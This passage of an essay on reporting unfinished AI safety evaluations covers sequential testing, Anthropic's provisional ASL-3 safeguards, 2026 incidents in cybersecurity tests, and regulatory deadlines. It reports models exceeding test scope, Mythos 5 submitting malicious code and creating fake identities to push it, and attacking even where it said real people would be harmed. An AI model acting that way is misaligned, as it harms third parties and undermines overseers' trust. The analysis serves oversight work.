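Critics can also object that people stop listening to repeated alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are over a limit, and a warning rule catches 4 of them. If the rule wrongly flags 20% of the other 95, only 4 of its 23 warnings are correct. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, roughly 4 in 5 warnings are correct.

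This objection is hard to answer fully. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 5%, most warnings issued near that threshold will turn out to be unfounded, even though each was reasonable. A partial solution is for the developer to alert its own engineers, regulators and anyone directly at risk on weak evidence, and wait for somewhat stronger evidence before alerting the public. The developer should also withdraw unfounded warnings as prominently as it issued them, and publish how many of its past warnings proved correct.

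Finally, developers could time their warnings to serve their own interests. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities, so a company might issue one just before a launch or a funding round. It might also hold back a damaging warning until a busy news day. A written trigger with a deadline limits both tactics. For example, the developer could commit to publishing within two working days of the evidence reaching 5, and record when that happened so that outsiders could check whether it delayed.

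### A dangerous capability in the first tenth of the run

Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended simulated network once in its first 20 attempts, with 180 still to run. The remaining attempts can show how reliably the model succeeds, but they can't show that it is unable to. The developer should first check that the success is real, because the model may have cheated or the grader may have made a mistake, and checking a single attempt can take hours instead of weeks. The developer should then add safeguards, tell those at risk and publish the finding, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

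The notice should claim only what the attempts have shown. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts, the notice can say that the model has done this once, but the evidence that it does so 5% of the time is weak. The ordinary 90% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 21.6%, and even that assumes the evaluators looked at the results only once.

Suppose instead that the agent in the running example takes the forbidden action in 4 of its first 20 attempts. This brings the evidence to 6.7, which is enough to issue a warning but not to claim that the agent has breached the limit. An agent exactly at the limit would have a 1.6% chance of failing at least 4 of 20 attempts. If it is safe to continue, the developer should publish the warning and finish the test run, because stopping here would probably overstate the failure rate.

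### A clean result at half-way on release day

Now suppose the agent has no failures in its first 100 attempts, and the launch is that afternoon. If the developer prespecified a look at 100 attempts and ran the tasks in random order, the agent has passed, because the corrected two-look rule allows a pass with no failures at that point.

If the developer planned to check the results only once, after 200 attempts, having no failures in the first 100 doesn't yet justify announcing a pass. The result is encouraging, because an agent whose failure rate is at the limit would achieve it only 0.6% of the time. But a developer who checked early because of the launch might also have announced a pass after one failure, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have. "Half-way" could also mean that ten of 20 evaluations are finished and the other ten have not started. Ten clean evaluations of hacking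 and fraud, for example, provide almost no evidence about biological weapons.

Dangerous behaviour may also appear only after the test ends. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The review was too short to test long-running tasks hard enough.

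The developer can delay the launch until the test run is finished, or it can launch with the safeguards it would need if the remaining results were bad and remove them later if the results are good. Anthropic chose the second option in May 2025.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds for its models and requires stronger protections for any model that reaches them. A model reached one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company then had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) instead of its usual ASL-2.

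When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Given this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them while it continued the evaluation.

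As in the running example, the policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. According to Anthropic, a model needed the higher standard if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The company also wanted to practice using the new protections before they became essential, and said it might remove them if the evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold.

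The main safeguard in users' conversations was classifiers that monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, initially about biological weapons. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and would use extra computing power. It planned to track false positives and exempt some vetted users. Other controls protected the model's weights from theft, for example by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that stored them.

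This was a sensible way to act on an unfinished evaluation. Most users kept access to the model, and Anthropic said openly that it hadn't settled whether the model needed ASL-3. But releasing the model also implied that the ASL-3 protections were sufficient. Anthropic supported this partly by determining that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4. It had also tested the classifiers with red-teamers, who found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had fixes for them. The announcement set no date for deciding whether the model needed ASL-3.

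A provisional status also makes it harder to hold a company to its promises. In the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticised the release, a reader asked how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. If a commitment applies only once a model has definitely crossed a threshold, a company can postpone it by leaving the evaluation unfinished. Commitments tied to a threshold should therefore also apply to the provisional status.

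By 2026, Anthropic offered different access to its most capable models. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers and offered its sibling, Mythos 5, without them by invitation. This limits who can use the model without classifiers, but that group includes testers, so a failure during a test can affect real people.

### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, AISI and Anthropic discovered separate cases of models attacking real targets during cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic believed its models had none.

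| Date in 2026 | AISI's test | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | | Anthropic reviews old records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner and the affected organisations |
| 28 July | AISI detects unusual data transfers and stops the related evaluations | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic publishes a first report |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a first report | |
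| 31 August | Anthropic says its analysis is continuing | Anthropic says its analysis is continuing |
| September | | Anthropic revises its explanation and adds a fourth incident |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses | |

AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week after the incident was discovered. The institute had run 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those attempts, it found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited real effects.

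Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other affected parties. It reported the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents, and said it didn't know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It also admitted that it had not monitored the test closely enough to catch the behaviour as it happened. On the same day, Anthropic said it would investigate too, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

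AISI's first report was a good warning because it gave the facts before AISI had a full explanation. AISI promised to share more but didn't say when, and published the full analysis 11 weeks later, on 23 October (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 attempts.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind AISI's analysis, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This pattern is more worrying than if the model had simply mistaken real people for part of an exercise. Other companies' models showed similar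 results, though less prominently.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved far less. Three months of work had confirmed the warning, but the two organisations still disagreed about how to interpret this result. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

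### A reassurance that did not last

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) six days after identifying the incidents. The report described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in one case by publishing a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and said it would update the post if any details changed.

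The report also gave an explanation that made the incidents less alarming. Anthropic believed they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It said the models had attacked real systems because the instructions told them they had no internet access. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its most recent model had stopped when it identified the target as real.

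By 31 August, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as purely operational. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task as alignment problems. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

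Anthropic's optimism about the most recent model rested partly on a single attempt in which the model stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the first result may have been luck.

The factual part of the first report was more accurate. The three incidents had happened as described, but Anthropic had missed a fourth because its search left out some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Despite the undercount, readers who took precautions because of the first report had good reason to.

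Anthropic said its early analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose quickly. It could have disclosed the same facts just as quickly and marked the cause as unknown. If it had waited until September to disclose anything, other companies would have had less reason to check their own tests in the meantime. Anthropic had started its own review only because OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July.

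### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats incidents much as this argument recommends. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow the code to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

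| What the model led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The initial report must describe what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. If the company lacks some of the required information, it must say so in the report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

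Under these deadlines, authorities hear about a danger before anyone can fully explain it. Regular updates also prevent the long silences that followed both first reports in 2026. A public announcement doesn't replace a report to regulators, and incident reports under the code don't automatically become public.

The code has stricter rules for reporting that a model's risks are acceptable. A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by then. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim Model Report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It must also describe any important ways the model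 changes the wider risks from AI.

The interim report may leave out the evaluation results, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports, so for up to three weeks the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it. A reassuring conclusion shouldn't arrive before its evidence, but the harm is limited because the company must already have finished its assessment. It can delay only the paperwork, so it can't release a model first and complete the required tests later.

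The code also requires a new Model Report when events seriously undermine the old one. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss or further training that changes what the model can do. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The company must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a changelog that gives a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed, which makes selective corrections easier to spot.

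Even small changelog entries matter. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a changelog to the report. One entry clarified that red-teamers had tested one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the original could have thought the testing was more complete than it was.

California and New York also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a deadline of 72 hours. The California law also requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release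 of a new frontier model, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That prohibition could apply to a careless reassurance, but it might not apply to a true statement that leaves out that the test is only half finished.

### What an interim report must state

Under the CONSORT checklist, clinical researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping rules, and why the trial ended. The checklist's 2020 extension covers adaptive trials, in which researchers can change the trial in response to interim results, following a plan set in advance. They have to report which changes they planned, which they made and how they kept interim results confidential.

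The nearest equivalent for AI is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Developers should name the exact model version, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and say what would show their conclusions to be wrong. They should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release.

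*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with three companies' reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed at the time. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. All three included results from versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for them.

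A score can be falsely reassuring when the report leaves out details about the method. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of the virology test in which the model chose a single answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When the test's maker later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier version may have hidden a real improvement.

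An interim report needs to state how much of the planned test run is finished and how many times anyone has looked at the results, along with six other items. STREAM's checklist doesn't include the first two.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Share completed | One failure in 20 attempts is much weaker evidence than ten in 200 |
| What is missing, and why | Crashed or unfinished attempts may include more failures |
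| Looks taken | Extra looks raise the error rate of an ordinary test |
| Stopping rule | A run that ends on a good result tends to understate the failure rate |
| Model version | The released model may behave differently from the tested one |
| Data cut-off | Newer results may already point the other way, as in AstraZeneca's vaccine trial |
| A valid interval | An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only for a single look |
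| Date of the next update | Readers can notice if the developer goes quiet |

Evaluators can issue a warning with some of these items marked as unknown. The lack of a proper interval, for example, would be a poor reason to delay telling people that an agent has attacked their systems. A reassurance should include all eight items, because a missing one could hide the reason the result looks good.

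### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the developer in the running example finds 1 failure after 100 of the 200 attempts. Under the corrected two-look rule, the agent has not passed and the test must continue. A bad notice might read:

> Our new agent is safe. In rigorous testing, it deleted its activity log in just 1% of attempts, significantly below our 5% safety limit (p = 0.037). It is available to all customers from today.

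The two percentages and the p-value are correct, which makes the notice persuasive. But the p-value assumes the results are checked only once, and the notice doesn't mention that half the attempts haven't been run. The agent could still miss the pass mark. If its true failure rate is 3%, it has a 35% chance of failing at least 4 of the remaining 100 attempts, which would bring its total failures above 4.

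A good notice is longer and less exciting:

> Our safety test is not finished, and this is an interim result. We do not yet know whether our agent meets our safety limit, which is to delete its own activity log in fewer than 5% of attempts. We have completed and graded 100 of 200 planned attempts, each on a different task, in random order. None crashed, and the other 100 have not started. The agent deleted the log once. Our 90% confidence sequence, which allows for repeated looks, runs from 0.02% to 5.4%, so the rate could still be above the limit. This was the first of two looks that we planned before testing began. Our rule allowed us to stop now only if there were no failures. At 200 attempts, the agent will pass if it has 4 failures or fewer in total. These results include every attempt up to 6 p.m. on 12 May. We are testing version 3.2, built on 2 May, and will not change it during the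 test. Until the test ends, a person must approve every file deletion by the agent. We will publish the final result by 21 May, whatever it is.

The developer doesn't have to publish a notice like this every time it checks the results, but it must if it releases the agent before the test ends or if someone has already quoted the 1% figure in public. If the agent then fails 4 of the remaining 100 attempts, the developer has to report on 21 May that the agent missed the pass mark with 5 failures, and leave the interim notice online beside the final result.
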